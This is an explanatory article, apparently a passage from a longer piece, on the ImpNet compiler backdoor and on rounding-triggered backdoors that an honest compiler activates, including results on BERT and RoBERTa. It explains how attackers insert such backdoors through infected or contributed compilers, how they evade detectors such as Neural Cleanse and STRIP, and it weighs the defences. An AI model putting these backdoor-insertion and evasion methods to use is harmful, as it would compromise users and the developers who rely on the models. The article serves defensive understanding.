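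Whether such a proof is possible depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot hide the trigger rule cryptographically. If training can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. The result assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs. It does not cover backdoors inserted through tampered random numbers, directly edited weights or a compiler.

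Comparing the compiled model's outputs live with those of the uncompiled model would not expose a backdoor in the weights, because both models would contain it and give the same answer.

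## Supply-chain risk, remedies and the paper's reception

To use ImpNet, an attacker has to control the compiler, or at least the part that generates code for one kind of hardware. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways such an attacker could reach a user.

### Three routes to the user

The simplest route is to publish a precompiled model. The attacker runs the infected compiler privately and uploads the machine code, so they don't need access to anyone else's software. The victim only has to download the file and run it. The paper considers this a small step from downloading trained weights, which is already common. It accepts that someone who distributes a model could just as easily plant a different kind of backdoor, but argues that ImpNet is harder to detect, doesn't change the model's output on clean inputs and can survive retraining. The last advantage matters little on this route,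 because a user who has only machine code normally can't retrain the model.

An attacker can also distribute the infected compiler as a ready-made binary. This exposes every model the victim compiles, including models the victim trained on carefully checked data. The attack works if the victim installs the binary without confirming that it matches the published source code. Clifford and colleagues expect most users not to check, because modern compilers are very complex and outside specialists often manage them.

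The remaining route is to contribute malicious code to a genuine compiler. The attacker offers a new optimisation step, or a backend for a chip that the compiler does not yet support, and hides the code that inserts the backdoor inside it. If the maintainers accept the contribution, their official releases will carry the attack. Success depends on whether the maintainers accept components without source code, and whether they read every line or only test that the new code works under normal conditions, which would not expose ImpNet.

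ImpNet's working demonstration shows what an attacker who controls TVM can do, but not that a malicious contributed backend would give an attacker enough control. The compiler has already lowered the graph by the time backend code runs, so the attacker would have to add the backdoor to the operator IR. The version that worked changed the graph IR, through TVM's main build function. The timing variant, which targeted the operator IR, never ran successfully.

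### The PyTorch incident

The final version of the paper cites a real attack on machine learning developers, which happened about three months after the preprint appeared. PyTorch (2022) reported that people who installed its nightly version, a daily test release, on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 could have received a malicious package. PyTorch kept a package called torchtriton on its own server, and someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI priority, so the attacker did not have to change PyTorch's source code.

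The fake package contained a program that collected the computer's name, the user's name, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out through encrypted address-lookup requests. The program ran only when other code explicitly imported the package, which PyTorch does not do by default. The stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch learned of the attack on 30 December, switched to a package with a new name and reserved that name on PyPI.

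The attack stole data rather than inserting a backdoor into a model, and PyTorch's account mentions no change to any model's output. It still supports the paper's point about infected binaries. The fake package imitated Triton, which is itself a compiler for graphics processors, and for several days developers installed a stranger's binary in its place. The final version of the paper also cites a 2018 case in which a hacker added a backdoor to a popular JavaScript library to steal bitcoin.

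### Provenance, signatures and audits

The main remedy Clifford and colleagues propose is evidence of provenance for the whole chain, showing where the data, architecture, compiler and hardware specification came from and how they were made. For safety-critical uses, they urge users to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody outside the company can verify. They also ask compiler maintainers to watch their source code closely, even if this means supporting fewer kinds of hardware.

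Digital signatures provide part of this evidence. A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. If pip had required PyTorch's signature on torchtriton, it would have rejected the substitute. But a signature cannot show that the publisher's tools were clean. A company that unknowingly compiles its model with an infected compiler will sign the backdoored program. The user therefore has to trust the signer's whole supply chain as well as the signer.

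Some machine-learning provenance methods address other problems. Proof-of-Learning lets developers show that they did the computation needed to train a model, which helps settle disputes about stolen models. According to the preprint, this would not help detect ImpNet, which enters after training.

With reproducible builds, several people compile the same source code independently and check that they get identical files. This would expose a compiler binary that did not match its source, as long as at least one person used clean tools. The check would miss malicious code that the maintainers had accepted, because every build would include it.

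Users could check a compiled model in the same way if the publisher released the original model, the compiler version and the settings. They would need their own clean compiler. The publisher would probably also have to record the loop arrangement TVM selected, because a second search for the fastest code might produce a different one.

Childress and colleagues also recommend diverse double-compiling, which David Wheeler proposed in 2005 to counter Thompson's self-reinserting backdoor. The checker compiles a compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original binary was built faithfully from that source and the build is reproducible, the new binary should match it exactly. Machine learning compilers do not normally compile themselves, so this check would mainly apply to the ordinary compiler used to build them.

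These safeguards were not yet standard for compiled models in mid-2025. Childress and colleagues list signing at compile time and wider use of reproducible builds as short-term goals, and say that developers rarely compare the exported model with the one they validated. They add that the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI risk management framework call for provenance but have no clauses on the integrity of a model's architecture.

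Auditing the compiler's source code is the most direct defence against a malicious contribution, but Clifford and colleagues give it only a moderate chance of success. Static analysis tools look for known types of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. ImpNet's insertion code is free of such errors but does something the maintainers do not want, so the authors believe that only a person reading line by line would find it. They say that teams rarely read code this way now because their tools have become so complex.

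The authors did not try to disguise their changes to TVM, so their work does not test how well reviewers would spot a disguised version. An audit protects users only if their binary was built from the audited source, which a reproducible build can confirm.

Clifford and colleagues considered a defence that does not depend on trusting the compiler, in which a developer compiles each layer of a model separately and connects the layers afterwards. No single run of the compiler would then handle both the model's input and its final output, so it could not build a direct path between them. But they object that a redesigned backdoor could pass its signal from layer to layer. Using a different compiler for each layer would make this harder, but would also expose the developer to attacks on more compilers. Even if only the first layer's compiler were infected, it could scramble that layer's output,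 which might be enough to crash a self-driving car. Clifford and colleagues do not recommend this defence and report no test of it. It would probably also slow the model down, because the compiler could no longer fuse operations from different layers.

### Formally verified compilers

The October 2022 preprint of ImpNet concluded that trustworthy machine learning requires formally verified compilers, whose developers prove mathematically that the compiled program behaves as the original specifies. It cited CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, as evidence that this is feasible, and accepted that models might run more slowly as a result. The conclusion of the 2024 version no longer calls for verified compilers.

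A complete proof of this kind would rule out ImpNet, because it would have to cover every input, including those that contain the trigger. The preprint mentions two difficulties. People also have to trust the software that checks the proof, and a correct optimisation can still break a security measure. For example, a compiler may remove an instruction that wipes a password from memory because the program doesn't use that memory again.

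Machine learning adds the problem of rounding. Neural network compilers routinely change results by tiny amounts, so a proof has to specify which differences are acceptable. Chen and colleagues (2025) discuss a tool that checks individual transformations in MLIR, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, instead of proving the whole compiler correct. It supports only a limited set of transformations and mainly checks for logical errors. Rounding differences are usually not logical errors, so the tool does not address them.

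### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

Chen and colleagues showed that these rounding differences are enough for an attack. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers reorder and combine calculations to save time. In the paper's example, a compiler replaces

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1.0

with

0.1x + 0.2

The two are equal in algebra, but their rounded results may differ.

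The paper distinguishes three standards for a compiled model:

- Semantic equivalence means that it gives exactly the same scores as the original for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence means that it gives the same label for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence means that it gives the same label for every input that someone has tested.

Compilers do not achieve semantic equivalence between a model and its compiled version, and testing can show only that the two make the same observable decisions on the inputs tested. A backdoor could therefore affect inputs nobody has tested.

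In this case the attacker trains the model and sets its weights so that, when the trigger is present, the tiny change from compilation activates a part of the network that otherwise stays inactive. Later layers turn that activation into the attacker's chosen label. The victim downloads the model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with a genuine compiler.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor, which gave 36 combinations. The table shows how often images containing the trigger received the attacker's label.

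| Test images | Possible labels | Success before compilation | Success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two models | 10 | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, two models | 100 | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, two models | 200 | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

The attack's success rates before compilation are close to chance. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 100% after compilation, which is slightly too high. Four of the 36 combinations, all with the same model, were just under 97%, and the rest were at least 99.88%. The abstract also gives 100% agreement between the original and compiled models on clean images, but the detailed results range from 99.91% to 100%. The attack also worked about 99% of the time on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

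Four detection tools, Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP, found nothing suspicious before compilation. This is unsurprising because the trigger had no effect at that stage. The attack can also be limited to one compilation setting. One model responded to its trigger 99.79% of the time when PyTorch's compiler compiled it for the graphics processor, but only at chance level in the five other settings. A user who tested the model with a different compiler would have missed the backdoor.

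Unlike ImpNet, this backdoor depends on the weights, so further training weakens it. For three of the models, its success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, still above the clean models' rates of 10%, 10% and 1%.

Chen and colleagues found near-tied inputs for 31 of 100 popular models. These are weaker evidence of danger, although the paper calls them "natural triggers". The researchers made them from ordinary photographs whose labels changed when the model was compiled. They replaced the less important pixels with random values for as long as the label still changed in at least 80% of trials, and called the remaining pixels the trigger.

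The trials used fairly large triggers surrounded by random values rather than ordinary pictures. The results show that popular models and their compiled versions can give different outputs for the same input, but not that an attacker could add a small mark to any photograph and choose its label.

Verifying the compiler's provenance does not prevent the deliberate attack, because the compiler is genuine. Its signature is valid, its binary matches its source, and an auditor would find only standard optimisations. A reproducible build of the model would reproduce the backdoor. Even a proof that compilation changes each calculation only slightly would not rule out the attack, because the model amplifies these changes.

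Evidence about who trained the model, and how, would be more useful. Clifford and colleagues ask for provenance across the whole supply chain, which would include this evidence, but their narrower advice about compilers does not cover it. Running the uncompiled model alongside the compiled one should also expose the attack.

### Reception

Anderson's post on Light Blue Touchpaper and Schneier's notice of 11 October 2022 mostly repeated the paper's message. Schneier called the work "interesting research" but did not assess it further. One of his readers, Clive Robinson, objected to Anderson's call to secure "everything", arguing that nobody can do so because attacks can start as low as the physics of the electronic components. Robinson suggested building on existing work that uses two compilers to guard against a malicious one.

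Chen and colleagues cite ImpNet briefly to distinguish their own attack from one that modifies the compiler. A survey by Childress and colleagues treats compiler-based backdoors as one of four main categories of architectural backdoor, alongside those from a model's design, automated design tools and combinations of methods. It uses ImpNet as the example of a compiler that rewrites the IR. Childress and colleagues adapted their classification from a paper by Langford and colleagues, three of whose five authors also co-wrote ImpNet, so the category is not entirely independent recognition of the work.

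*Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no category for attacks like ImpNet. Its index lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks. This may reflect the taxonomy's scope. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, whereas ImpNet adds ordinary program logic to an already trained model.

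Childress and colleagues also claim that compiler-level backdoors have appeared in practice. In one passage they call findings by the security company Protect AI the "first confirmed examples" and say the hidden branches entered the models while developers were exporting them. Elsewhere in the survey they call the same findings suspicious but unconfirmed, because no public analysis has shown that the branches can be triggered.

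The cited source supports only the more cautious description. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* explains in general terms a warning from the company's scanner, and describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from a model's input to its output. It does not name an affected model, describe a trigger or specify when a branch was added.

The totals in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) do not settle the matter either, because the company gives no separate count of architectural backdoors. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. These issues cover every kind of problem, including files that could run harmful code when opened.

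The same warning still appeared in July 2026, when a Palo Alto Networks scan result, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, labeled an Nvidia model "suspicious" under the code for architectural backdoors. The label is automated and does not confirm a backdoor. Legitimate models often contain parallel paths too, such as skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers, so a scanner that looks for unusual paths may flag harmless designs. None of these warnings identifies a backdoor added by a compiler.
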